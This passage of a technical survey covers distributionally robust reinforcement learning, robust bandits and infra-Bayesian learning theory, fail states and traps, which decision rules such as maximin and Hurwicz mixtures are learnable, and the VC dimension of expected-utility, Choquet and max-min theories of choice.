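1 + 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 2.79

with the better action and 2.71 with the worse one. But the learner never sees the bad state during training, so its data are identical in both versions. If it guesses, it loses 0.04 per episode on average, and a thousandth episode teaches it no more than the first. By chaining such examples, Lu and colleagues obtain a regret of at least order ρ·T·K. Zheng and Lin (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation*, prove the same lower bound for games between two players.

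The problem is easy with a simulator that can start in any state, because the learner can try both actions in the bad state. The learner can also solve it with past data that cover the bad state.

Even when every state is reachable, a learner may be unable to gather the data it needs in practice. Suppose the nominal system moves from the good state to the bad one with probability 2^(−T), where T is the number of steps per episode. With 30 steps, this happens about once in a billion transitions from the good state. Dong and colleagues claimed that learning is efficient when every transition has positive probability, but Lu and colleagues later found an error in the proof.

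### Making the worst state hopeless

Learning becomes possible if no action can improve the outcome in the worst state. Lu and colleagues assume that the lowest robust value among all states is zero, which they call vanishing minimal value. This holds if there is a fail state, which gives no reward and which the system can't leave. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) gives the example of a robot that falls and can't get up, and Zheng and Lin mention patients who die and players whose game is over.

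When a state worth zero is available, the worst case under total variation moves a share ρ of the probability from the best outcomes to that state. In the one-step example with values of 10 and 0, this left 0.7 × 10 = 7, which equals 0.8 × 8.75, where 8.75 is the average over the worst 80% of the nominal outcomes. Lu and colleagues prove that, whenever such a state is available, the robust average is 1 − ρ times the average over the worst 1 − ρ of the nominal outcomes. The learner can estimate that average from nominal data alone.

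Their algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated value of actions it has rarely tried, so that it explores them. It finds a policy within ε of the best after about

min(T, 1/ρ) · T²·S·A/ε²

episodes, up to logarithmic factors. For ρ = 0 this is the ordinary rate, and for larger ρ it is lower, as with a simulator.

A designer can always add a fail state to the model without changing the best policy for the nominal system, but this does change the robust problem. In the example with the good and bad states, the worst-case transition would lead to the fail state instead of the bad one. The robust value would be 2.71 whichever action the policy takes in the bad state, so the learner would have no reason to prepare for that state. If the real system then reaches the bad state, the policy may choose the worse action. The added state makes the guarantee learnable by weakening it, so I would rely on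 the fail-state assumption only where the system can really fail that way.

### Rare states under KL and chi-square

*Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) points out that KL and chi-square balls avoid the extreme form of the problem because they allow no new next states. But nature can still make a rarely visited state common, even with a fail state.

Suppose the next state is worth 10 with probability 90%, 1 with probability 5%, and 0 with probability 5%, and the last is a fail state:

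| Value of the next state | Nominal law | Total variation, radius 0.3 | Chi-square, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 19% |
| 0 (fail state) | 5% | 35% | 21% |

Under total variation, nature moves all the shifted probability to the fail state. Chi-square heavily penalizes a large increase in the probability of one rare outcome, so nature spreads the change over both bad outcomes. The state worth 1 becomes almost four times as likely, and the learner has to know how to act there.

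He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, measure this difficulty with the supremal visitation ratio, C. This is the largest factor by which the worst case can raise the probability of visiting any state at any step, under any policy. They prove that regret after K episodes must grow at least as fast as √(C·K) for total variation, KL and chi-square balls, and their algorithm matches this dependence on C and K. The number of episodes needed for accuracy ε is therefore proportional to C/ε². When C is moderate, the learner needs no fail state. But C can grow exponentially with the number of actions, A. In one construction it is 2^(2A), about a million for ten actions.

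The learner can't measure C directly in advance, because it depends on the nominal law and on nature's response to every policy. In a small simulated system where He and colleagues could calculate C, the learned policy fell further behind the best one as C increased. In another, all the robust policies did better than an ordinary policy when the test system differed greatly from the training system.

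Adding an opponent makes coverage even harder. *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation* (Zhou and Wei, 2026) studies two players with opposed interests, where the worst-case environment favors the second player. The learner needs data on the states that arise when either player deviates from the current strategies, so the algorithm sometimes plays such deviations on purpose. Its guarantees still require a condition linking the states visited in nominal play to those that matter in the worst case.

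## Can the worst-case set itself be learned from experience?

Over many rounds, a learner that doesn't know the worst-case set at first can earn almost as much reward as it could have guaranteed by knowing it. This requires hypotheses with enough structure and an environment in which the learner can recover from any mistake. The learner doesn't need to identify the set, because not knowing about harmful responses that never occur doesn't reduce its reward.

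### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

In the robust Markov decision processes of the last section, the learner knew the size and shape of the uncertainty set and had to estimate only its centre. An agent in the physical world rarely knows the set's size and shape. It could instead assume that one of its models is exactly right. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) consider this assumption unrealistic because the world is far more complex than anything the agent can compute.

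Other learners make the assumption even harder to satisfy. Suppose Alice and Bob play a repeated game, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may lie outside it. So if Alice's strategy is in the class, Bob may need one outside it to do well, which would make Alice's assumption about him false.

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, proposes hypotheses that describe only what is predictable. For each action, a hypothesis gives a credal set of distributions over outcomes, without specifying which of them will apply on a given occasion. In one of Kosoy's examples, a city sets its traffic lights every day. The residents of one neighbourhood make a steady average number of leisure trips, but the split between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights themselves.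 A hypothesis specifies the expected total but not the split.

Suppose there are 1,000 trips, and drivers wait an average of 20 seconds on the beach road and 40 on the cinema road. The total wait can then be anything from 20,000 to 40,000 seconds. If other settings make the average wait 30 seconds on both roads, the total will be 30,000 seconds whatever the residents do.

### Regret against the worst-case value

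A bandit problem is one in which a learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees only the outcome of that action. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine. In Kosoy's version, which later papers call robust bandits, an adversary first picks a true hypothesis h* from a class that the learner knows. Each of T rounds then has three steps:

1. The learner chooses an action x.
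2. The adversary chooses any distribution in the credal set h*(x).
3. The learner sees an outcome y drawn from that distribution and receives the reward r(x, y), where r is a known function.

The adversary's choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. The benchmark is the best reward per round that anyone who knew h* could guarantee:

V* = max over x of [ min over P in h*(x) of E_P[r(x, y)] ]

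regret = T·V* − expected total reward

For example, take two actions that pay either 1 or 0, and a class of two hypotheses:

| | Chance that A pays | Chance that B pays | V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | at least 60% | 50% | 0.6 |
| Hypothesis 2 | at least 20% | 50% | 0.5 |

A good learner starts with A and keeps playing it unless its average reward falls clearly below 0.6. Suppose hypothesis 2 is true. If A keeps yielding a reward 60% of the time, the learner never discovers that hypothesis 2 is true, but its average reward is still above the benchmark of 0.5. If A yields less, the learner soon rules out hypothesis 1 and switches to B. The adversary can delay the switch by giving high rewards at first, but those rewards make up for the later losses.

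Agnostic regret, the usual measure when none of the hypotheses has to be true, compares the learner with the best fixed action in hindsight. Suppose that after the switch to B, A would have given a reward 90% of the time. Over the next 1,000 rounds, the learner gets about 500 rewards from B. That is the most anyone could guarantee under hypothesis 2, so its robust regret doesn't grow, but its agnostic regret over those rounds is about 400.

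Low agnostic regret implies low robust regret, because the best action under h* would have earned at least V* per round on average. With few actions, standard algorithms for adversarial bandits such as Exp3 achieve low agnostic regret, so they solve the robust problem too. With infinitely many actions, those methods need the reward itself to depend on the action in a regular way, for instance linearly. A slight change in the traffic lights might send many drivers to another road, which would break that condition. Robust bandits require regularity only in the credal sets.

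### An ellipsoid that grows

Kosoy proved a regret bound of order √T for a broad class of problems with linear structure, but did not give an efficient algorithm. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, October 2026) gives polynomial-time learners for a special case. There, actions are points in one ball and outcomes are points in another. The reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations between the action and the expected outcome, such as "beach trips plus cinema trips equals 1,000".

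If we write an action x and an expected outcome m as one vector (1, x, m), the equations confine this vector to an unknown linear subspace. The learner keeps an ellipsoid that represents its current estimate of the responses the adversary can make. The ellipsoid starts small and grows when the adversary does something new, whereas many learners start with a large set of possibilities and shrink it.

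The simpler of the two learners works in blocks of n rounds:

1. If the ellipsoid contains no possible outcome for some action, choose that action. Otherwise, choose the action with the highest worst-case reward over the outcomes in the ellipsoid.
2. Play the action n times and average the outcomes.
3. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, enlarge the ellipsoid in that direction. Otherwise, leave it alone.

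Averaging n outcomes leaves an error of about 1/√n, so every point in the ellipsoid is within about that distance of the true subspace. The ellipsoid may lack many of the adversary's real options, so the learner's worst-case estimates are optimistic, apart from an error of about 1/√n. If a block's average outcome falls inside the ellipsoid, its average reward was at least the optimistic estimate, and so at least V* minus about 1/√n. The block then adds at most about √n to the regret.

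A block that enlarges the ellipsoid can add as much as order n, but there are few of these. Each enlargement more than doubles the determinant of the matrix that defines the ellipsoid. Since actions and outcomes are bounded, the determinant can double only about log n times in each dimension. The total regret is therefore, up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

n + (T/n)·√n = n + T/√n

which is smallest, at order T^(2/3), when n is about T^(2/3). With two-dimensional actions and outcomes and a billion rounds, there are 1,000 blocks of a million rounds each. By Kosoy and Pathak's bound, at most 219 of them can enlarge the ellipsoid.

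### From T^(2/3) to √T

The second learner doesn't wait for a fixed number of rounds when an action is clearly going badly. Let p(x, y) be the squared length of (1, x, y), measured so that p equals 1 on the boundary of the ellipsoid. The learner plays the action with the highest value of

min over all outcomes y of [ r(x, y) + λ·p(x, y) ]

An outcome outside the ellipsoid is no longer excluded, but the penalty λ·p makes it count for less. After each round, the learner recomputes the average outcome of the current block. It ends the block and enlarges the ellipsoid once p times the number of rounds in the block reaches 1. This takes 25 rounds if p stays at 0.04 and 10,000 if p stays at 0.0001.

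Up to logarithmic factors, a block of n rounds then has regret of at most about λ + n/λ. There are about log T blocks, so the total is about λ + T/λ. Choosing λ = √T gives regret of order √T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 1,000 over a million rounds, compared with 10,000 for the first learner. Kosoy and Pathak proved the T^(2/3) bound mostly themselves, and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved it to √T.

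No learner can guarantee regret better than order √T. Robust bandits include ordinary linear bandits as the case where each hypothesis fixes the expected reward of every action exactly, and linear bandits have a regret lower bound of order √T.

Both learners run in polynomial time. The difficult step is choosing the action, which combines a maximum over actions with a minimum over outcomes. Duality turns the minimum into a maximum, leaving a quadratic problem with at most nine constraints, whatever the number of dimensions. An algorithm by Daniel Bienstock solves such problems to any desired accuracy.

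The guarantees also require a condition called transversality, which rules out cases where the solutions of the equations touch the outcome set only at its boundary. Suppose the outcomes form a disc of radius 1 and the equations confine the expected outcome to a horizontal line. If the line is at height 0.99, the adversary can move the expected outcome 0.14 to either side within the disc, but at height 1 it can't move it at all. An error of 0.01 in the height can therefore change the worst-case reward substantially. Near the centre, the same error changes the adversary's reach by only 0.00005.

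Formally, for every solution of the equations that lies outside the outcome set, the distance to that set must be at least S times the distance to the nearest feasible outcome. For the line in the disc, S is half the length of the segment inside the disc, so it is 1 when the line passes through the centre and 0.14 when the line is at height 0.99. The regret bound grows polynomially with 1/S.

### Small changes that make the problem NP-hard

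The learner's efficiency depends on the balls and on the form of the equations. Kosoy and Pathak show that the problem becomes NP-hard if

- the outcomes form a simplex, the set of all ways to divide a total of 1 among several categories,
- the actions form a polytope such as a cube, or
- the coefficients of the outcome in the equations depend on the action.

In each case, a randomized polynomial-time learner with regret below poly(n) · T^(1−α), where n is the problem size and α > 0 is fixed, would imply that NP is contained in BPP, the class of problems that randomized algorithms can solve efficiently. A deterministic learner with the same regret bound would imply P = NP.

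The proof for the cube uses the problem of splitting a network's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Each corner of the cube represents one split, and the corner's worst-case reward rises with the number of links between the two groups. A network of 30 nodes gives a cube with 60 faces but more than a billion corners. A simplex has few corners, so if the actions form a simplex, running Exp3 on the corners is enough.

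In all three cases, finding the best action is hard even if we know the true hypothesis. An efficient learner would solve this problem, because we could simulate the learner against worst-case responses and pick one of its actions at random. With enough simulated rounds, that action would probably be close to optimal.

But learning can be hard even when planning is easy. In another construction, each hypothesis is that a particular group of k people are all friends with one another. The learner names k people, sees a list of friendships, and receives a reward equal to the share of pairs in its group who are friends. Planning is easy because anyone who knows the true hypothesis can name that group. But the adversary can show the same list every round, and if the list contains a group of k mutual friends, a learner with low regret must find one, which means solving the NP-complete clique problem.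 An efficient randomized learner would therefore imply NP = RP, where RP contains the problems that efficient randomized algorithms can solve without ever wrongly answering yes.

### Which classes are learnable at all?

Appel and Kosoy ask which classes of hypotheses allow regret of order T^p for some p below 1 when computation is unlimited. Their answer uses a quantity called the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient, which is based on the idea that a learner should choose actions that either earn a good reward or provide information about which hypotheses are true.

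Suppose the learner predicts a distribution of outcomes for each action. A hypothesis is compatible with the prediction if, for each action, the predicted distribution lies in or near the hypothesis's credal set. The learner's regret could be large if the reward guaranteed under a compatible hypothesis is much higher than the reward the learner expects from its own actions. The coefficient measures how large this gap can be for the best choice of actions and the worst prediction, given that the average squared distance from the credal sets is at most ε². It is "fuzzy" because a hypothesis at twice the permitted squared distance still counts, with half the weight.

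If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, the class isn't learnable in this sense. If it shrinks at least as fast as some power and the learner can make sufficiently accurate predictions, the class is learnable. The bounds on regret leave a gap, as the table shows, omitting the cost of making the predictions:

| Coefficient shrinks like | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
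|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | does not apply |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

Appel and Kosoy make the predictions by simulating a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits, on average, if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions fall outside that hypothesis's credal sets. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can therefore keep profiting, so the predictions can't keep falling outside a true hypothesis's credal sets. For 1,000 hypotheses, with probability at least 95%, the squared distances from the predictions to a true hypothesis's credal sets add up to at most ln(40,000) ≈ 10.6, however many rounds there are.

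The market also needs a pessimist. Suppose an action's average reward is at least 0.7 under a true hypothesis, its actual average reward is 0.8, and the market's prediction is 0.9. The prediction is consistent with the hypothesis but too high. The pessimist profits from such overestimates, which limits the total overestimate to about √T.

For the linear bandits that Kosoy studied, with outcomes from a finite set, this approach reduces the regret's dependence on the dimension of the hypothesis class from quadratic to linear, but it gives no efficient algorithm.

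### Robust reinforcement learning without a known set

The same theory covers reinforcement learning in episodes if we treat each episode as one round and the choice of a policy as the action. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, Appel and Kosoy prove that regret over T episodes can be as low as

H·√(S³·A·T)

up to logarithmic factors. They assume that, for at least one permitted behaviour of nature, the expected total reward from any point in an episode is at most 1.

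The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3) but depended less on the number of states. After adjusting for the different scales of reward, the new bound is smaller only when T exceeds S⁷·A, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 10 states and 5 actions, this threshold is 50 million episodes. No polynomial-time algorithm with regret of order √T is known for this setting. One exists for learners who can also observe the adversary's choices, but Appel and Kosoy consider that assumption unnatural here.

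In the last section, a learner that trained in the nominal system could fail because the worst case led to states it had never visited. The regret here counts only the rewards the learner receives while nature acts against it. If nature never sends the system to a bad state, not knowing what to do there adds nothing to the learner's regret. The guarantee doesn't cover how well the learned policy would do if nature later began sending the system there.

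### Infra-Bayesianism and irreversible mistakes

These results belong to infra-Bayesianism, a framework that Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, traces it to Kosoy's research agenda on AI alignment. The podcast AXRP (2021) introduced it as an answer to two problems: the true environment may be one the agent cannot consider, and it may be able to simulate what the agent will do and treat the agent accordingly.

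Infra-Bayesian hypotheses are often called laws. To define when a set of laws is learnable, we discount later losses by γ per round, as in the last section, and multiply the total by 1 − γ, so that a loss of 1 in every round gives a total of 1. The regret of a policy under a law is the policy's worst-case loss under that law minus the lowest worst-case loss that any policy achieves under it. A set of laws is learnable if we can choose one policy for each γ so that, under every law in the set, the regret goes to zero as γ approaches 1.

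As γ rises, temporary mistakes matter less, so the learner can explore more. If losses lie between 0 and 1, a mistake that affects only the first 1,000 rounds can raise the discounted average loss by up to 0.63 when γ is 0.999, but by only 0.01 when γ is 0.99999.

The regret from a permanent mistake stays the same however patient the agent is. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (Matolcsi, 2023) gives an example with two environments. In one, the first action leads to heaven (no loss ever again) if it is A and to hell (a loss of 1 in every later round) if it is B. In the other, the actions are reversed. If the agent chooses A with probability q, its regret is close to 1 − q in the first environment and q in the second, so its regret in one of them is at least about 1/2. An action that leads to such a permanent loss is called a trap. Traps block learning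 in both the classical and infra-Bayesian theories, since an ordinary environment is also a law.

Some classes have no traps. Any set of robust bandits is learnable in this sense, because each round offers the same options. Any set of laws with finitely many states is also learnable if the agent can always get from any state to any other, whatever the adversary does. Episodes also prevent traps, because each one starts afresh. But as Matolcsi points out, the real world is full of traps, death being the most obvious, and neither theory has a good account of what an agent should do about them.

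### What low regret rules out

Matolcsi also asks what low regret on a class of hypotheses implies about environments outside it. Suppose one action loses 1 per round, another loses nothing, and the agent observes a 0 or a 1 each round. A policy plays the losing action as long as the observations alternate between 0 and 1, and the other action from then on. If every round is an independent coin flip, the policy plays the losing action for about two rounds on average. Its regret is therefore very small on every ordinary bandit. But if the observations always alternate, it plays the losing action forever.

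A larger class can exclude this failure, but it will still lack other regular patterns. One of Matolcsi's examples is a sequence that is 1 in the square-free positions, those not divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any other square above 1, and 0 elsewhere. Suppose each 1 adds 3 to the agent's loss, and whenever a policy sees this sequence, it plays the action that adds 1 more. About 61% of the observations are 1s, so the average loss is 2.82, with 1.82 from the observations and 1 from the needless action.

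If the only law in the class allows every sequence of observations, the flawed policy still has no regret, because the worst case is a 1 in every round, a loss of 3 per round. If the class also contains the law that every fourth and every ninth observation is 0, with the rest unrestricted, then at most two thirds of the observations can be 1s under that law, and a sensible policy loses at most 2 per round. The flawed policy can lose 2.82, so it no longer has low regret. The larger class therefore rules out the failure, even though none of its laws fully describes the sequence. An ordinary class of finite-state models can't rule it out, because each of its models makes the sequence extremely unlikely.

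This is an advantage over the classical theory, but it depends on having a law that explains most of the good things that happen. Matolcsi describes an agent that has learned that touching a hot stove burns its hand and expects everything it can't predict to go as badly as possible. Then the rain stops and the agent finds a coin in its pocket. If no law allows for so much good luck, the theory no longer predicts what the agent will do, and the agent might touch the stove.

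One proposed remedy is to include laws that limit the average loss from unexplained events. Any such law must specify an averaging period. If the period is fixed, good and bad streaks that keep getting longer will violate every such law. If the period is the agent's whole lifetime, the law depends on γ, which the definition of learnability doesn't allow.

Choosing the best policy for a given prior over laws doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the observations spell out, in Morse code, a promise of a large reward for playing the action with the lower immediate reward until some later round. When that round comes, a new promise replaces the old one. Under a contrived prior, both Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents can keep playing that action for a large part of their effective lifetime.

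Matolcsi concludes that the approach is promising but that its guarantees for general environments are still weak. Appel and Kosoy's later bounds show how fast an agent can learn, but they don't remove this limitation. If the only true hypothesis in the class allows anything to happen, V* is only the reward that the agent can guarantee when nothing is predictable.

### Experiments with an infra-Bayesian agent

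Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small agent of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. After an observation, the agent keeps track of the reward that each distribution in its set assigned to the possibilities now ruled out. Suppose the reward for the agent's plan depends on a fair coin flip. Under distribution P, the plan earns 0 after heads and 20 after tails, and under Q it earns 10 and 0. The plan's average is 10 under P and 5 under Q, so Q is the worst case. If the coin lands heads and the agent forgets about tails, P becomes the worst case, and the agent may abandon a plan that it had good reason to choose. Remembering the rewards after tails keeps Q as the worst case.

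In the first test, one action pays with a probability between 30% and 70%, and another with a probability between 40% and 80%. Both probabilities can change every round. The agent always chooses the second action, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison is certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and some choose the first action. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second, so the test shows little advantage over a reasonable Bayesian.

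Another test used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave an open box containing $1. When the predictor's accuracy exceeded 55%, the agent took only the closed box, which is the best policy. The agent knew the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

The most informative test has two actions that pay 1 with probabilities of 30% and 70%, in an unknown order. In risky worlds, the better-paying action also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probability to the world being risky. The table compares it with a Bayesian agent that always chooses the action with the highest expected reward:

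| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian's because it kept avoiding the better action. Its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, unlike the √T regret of Kosoy and Pathak's learner. However, Aryal and colleagues measure regret against the best policy for the actual world, a harder benchmark than V*. They call the risky action a trap, but the agent can keep playing after a catastrophe, so the experiment doesn't test the effect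 of irreversible mistakes.

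## Which rules for deciding under uncertainty are learnable?

An agent that follows the maximin rule can learn to do almost as well as if it had known the true hypothesis from the start, which is not possible with some similar-looking rules. Learning someone else's rule by watching their choices is a separate problem. If that person follows maximin and there are three or more possible states of the world, no fixed number of observed choices is enough to predict the rest reliably.

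### A test for decision rules

The last section defined learnability in terms of worst-case loss. Kosoy proposes replacing the worst case in that definition with other ways of scoring a policy, to find out which of them still allow an agent to learn.

Under a given law, a policy can lead to different histories, depending on what nature does. Each way nature can behave produces average frequencies of actions and observations, with later rounds discounted. A decision rule scores the whole set of these possible frequencies, and the best policy is the one whose set scores highest. Under maximin, the score is the lowest average reward in the set. Kosoy considers rules whose score changes only slightly when the set changes slightly.

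A rule is learnable if an agent's score can get arbitrarily close to the highest possible score as the agent becomes more patient, whichever law in the class is true. The class must not contain traps, because they make maximin unlearnable too. A class has no traps if, for example, the agent can always force a return to the starting state.

According to Kosoy, maximin is learnable, as are fixed mixtures of the best and worst case. Rules that assume the best case also seem to be learnable. A rule that adds two maximin scores, one for each of two rewards, is not learnable in general.

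### Why adding two worst cases fails

Suppose a city chooses between two bus plans every day. It scores a policy by adding the worst-case average service in the north to the worst-case average service in the south. Plan B always gives each district 0.3. There are three hypotheses about plan A:

| | Service under plan A | Score of always choosing A | Score of always choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | Each day, nature gives 1 to either district and 0 to the other | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0.6 |
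| Hypothesis 2 | North always gets 1, south 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0.6 |
| Hypothesis 3 | South always gets 1, north 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0.6 |

The city has to keep choosing plan A whether it serves the north every day or the south every day, because hypothesis 2 may be true in the first case and hypothesis 3 in the second.

But under hypothesis 1, nature may serve only the north, in which case the city sticks with A and the south gets nothing. Or nature may serve only the south, and the north gets nothing. Each district's worst case is therefore 0, so the policy scores 0, although plan B would have scored 0.6. A policy that avoids this by often choosing B does badly under hypothesis 2 or 3.

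The two worst cases occur in different histories, and the city experiences only one history. In either, it sees total service of 1 per day, which is better than B's 0.6, so it has no reason to switch. When there is only a single reward, the learner sees low reward in a bad history and can respond.

A rule that adds the worst case of one reward to the best case of another can also be unlearnable. Suppose action X always earns 1 of the first reward, while action Y always earns none of the first and 1.1 of the second. If X never earns any of the second reward, X scores 1 and Y is better with 1.1. If X can earn up to 0.5 of the second reward, X is better with 1.5. A learner that has only seen X earn none of the second reward can't tell these cases apart. If it plays Y, which is the better action in the first case, its worst case for the first reward falls to 0, so in the second case it scores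 at most 1.1 instead of 1.5.

### Mixtures of the best and worst case

Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951 to score an option by

t · (best case) + (1 − t) · (worst case)

where t is a fixed number between 0 and 1, and both cases concern the same reward. Suppose action A pays between 20% and 90% of the time, as nature chooses, and action B pays 50% of the time. With t = ½, A scores 55% and B scores 50%, so Hurwicz's rule chooses A if there is only one round.

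Over many rounds, the agent can do better than either. It starts with A and switches to B for good if A's average falls clearly below 50%. Its average is then about 90% in the best case and 50% in the worst, for a score of 70%. No policy can improve on the best-case or the worst-case average, so in the long run this one is optimal whatever t is, for optimists and pessimists alike.

If there are finitely many actions, a learner can also come close to both numbers without knowing the hypothesis. Exp3, the bandit algorithm from the last section, earns almost as much as the best fixed action in hindsight, so it earns nearly the guaranteed amount in every history and nearly the highest possible amount when outcomes are as favorable as the hypothesis allows.

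This argument also works without fixed weights, for any continuous rule that depends only on the best and worst averages and increases with both, such as their product. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) notes that Hurwicz was mainly interested in this wider family, which includes rules whose weights change with the best and worst values.

Some decision rules let an agent act as if nature will cooperate. Under these rules, a policy's score never falls when the set of possibilities grows. One example is judging a policy only by its best case. Kosoy finds these rules uninteresting. They are also a poor model of caution, because knowing less never makes an option look worse.

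### Could learnability justify maximin?

Kosoy asks whether any learnable rules exist besides the mixtures and the rules that treat nature as an ally. Taken literally, the question has a positive answer when there are finitely many actions, because the product of the best and worst averages is such a rule. The answer can be negative only if we widen the family of mixtures to include rules like this one. No general answer seems to have appeared since. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak still supported maximin by citing axioms about preferences.

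A negative answer would provide a different kind of support. The axioms of Savage or of Gilboa and Schmeidler restrict how a person may rank options, but they don't address whether someone who ranks options that way can learn to do well. The economic literature on learning under ambiguity comes closer to that question, but according to *Learning Against Nature* (2026), it mostly studies the axioms and testable implications of rules for updating beliefs.

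Such a result would still leave the mixtures as alternatives to maximin, but Kosoy shows that maximin with a different set of distributions can reproduce a mixture's choice in any given decision. Suppose the probability of rain is between 20% and 80%, one bet pays 1 if it rains, and another pays 0.45 for certain. The mixture with t = ½ scores the rain bet at 0.5 and chooses it. Moving every distribution in the set halfway towards the best case for that bet, which is 80%, gives a new set that runs from 50% to 80%. With this set, plain maximin also values the rain bet at 0.5 and chooses it.

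The same construction works in general, because under the distribution that is best for the chosen option, no other option can do better than in its own best case. But the new set depends on what the agent wants. If the agent could bet against rain instead, the set would have to move the other way, so it is hard to regard it as a description of what the agent knows about the weather.

Maximin can also express other goals if we adjust the reward. If we subtract the most that any policy could have earned in each environment, maximin becomes minimax regret. It selects the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement over an existing one if we instead subtract what the existing policy would earn. Kosoy acknowledges that this generality is also a weakness, because a framework that can express almost any goal does little to constrain how an agent should behave. To be informative, the framework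 needs results about which classes are learnable and how difficult they are to learn.

### Learning a rule from someone's choices

Predicting another person's choices is a different problem. Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, measure how hard it is by applying the VC dimension to theories of choice.

The model has a finite number of states of the world, and each option specifies a payoff in every state. A questionnaire is a list of pairs of options, and the person picks one from each pair. A theory, such as expected utility, is a set of possible preferences. Its VC dimension is the length of the longest questionnaire for which the theory can explain every possible pattern of answers.

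Basu and Echenique imagine a theorist who presents supporting data to a sceptical journal editor. The theorist can't tamper with the answers but can choose the questions. If the number of questions is no greater than the theory's VC dimension, the theorist may have chosen them so that every possible pattern of answers fits the theory. With more questions than that, some pattern of answers would have refuted it.

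The comparison covers three theories, all for people who care only about the expected payoff, not risk. Expected utility uses a single probability distribution. Max-min expected utility, from Gilboa and Schmeidler, uses a set of distributions. Choquet expected utility gives each event a weight, but the weights need not add up like probabilities. In Ellsberg's example, drawing red and drawing black from urn B might each have weight 0.4, even though drawing one or the other has weight 1.

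| Number of states | Expected utility, VC dimension at most | Choquet, VC dimension between | Max-min, VC dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 and 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 and 9 | infinite |
| 10 | 10 | 252 and 1,025 | infinite |
| 20 | 20 | 184,756 and 1,048,577 | infinite |

Expected utility has a small dimension because of the independence axiom, which makes choosing between two options equivalent to accepting or rejecting their difference. The axiom also implies that a mixture of acceptable differences is acceptable. With two states, each difference is a point in the plane. Any four points in the plane can be split into two groups such that some mixture of the first group is also a mixture of the second. Someone who satisfies the axiom therefore can't accept every point in the first group and reject every point in the second. With S states, the same holds for any S + 2 points, so the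 dimension is at most S + 1. A slightly sharper argument for expected utility gives S.

Basu and Echenique state that the dimension is exactly S, but with two states it is 1. The belief is then a single probability, and each question divides its range at one point. Two questions therefore create at most three intervals, too few for the four possible patterns of answers. The dimension still grows linearly with S.

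In Choquet expected utility with ten states, there are 252 events that contain exactly five states. The theory allows each of these events to have a weight of either 1/2 or 1/3, independently of the others, as long as smaller events have weight 0 and larger ones have weight 1. Suppose each question asks whether a person would accept a bet that wins ½ if one of these events happens and loses ½ otherwise. The person accepts exactly the bets on events with weight 1/2, so the theory can explain any combination of answers to the 252 questions.

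### Why max-min has infinite dimension

With three states, a probability distribution is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. Each bet defines a straight line, and the distributions that give the bet a negative expected payoff lie on one side of it. We can draw a disc inside the triangle and choose a hundred bets whose lines each cut a small cap off the disc, so that no two caps overlap. Within the disc, each bet then has a negative expected payoff only in its own cap.

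A person whose set of distributions is the whole disc rejects all hundred bets, because each has a negative worst case. If we remove some of the caps from the disc, the remaining set is still convex, and the person accepts exactly the bets whose caps we removed. Every pattern of answers is possible, and the edge of a disc has room for any number of caps. (Basu and Echenique's proof uses an equivalent picture, in which the points are bets instead of beliefs.)

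With two states, the triangle becomes a line segment and the set of distributions becomes an interval. An interval has only two endpoints to adjust, so the dimension is 2.

Max-min expected utility can be refuted even though its VC dimension is infinite. If someone accepts two bets but rejects an equal mixture of them, those three answers rule out the theory. But because the dimension is infinite, supporting evidence is only as convincing as the choice of questions, however many there are, so the editor has to know how the theorist chose them.

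In ordinary PAC learning, the number of answers to random questions that an observer needs is proportional to the VC dimension. To predict 90% of new answers with 95% confidence when there are 20 states, the observer needs about 230 answers for expected utility and at least 1.8 million for Choquet, leaving out constants. For max-min with three or more states, no number of answers is enough for every set of distributions and every way of drawing the questions, because max-min can fit all the observed answers and still predict new ones badly.

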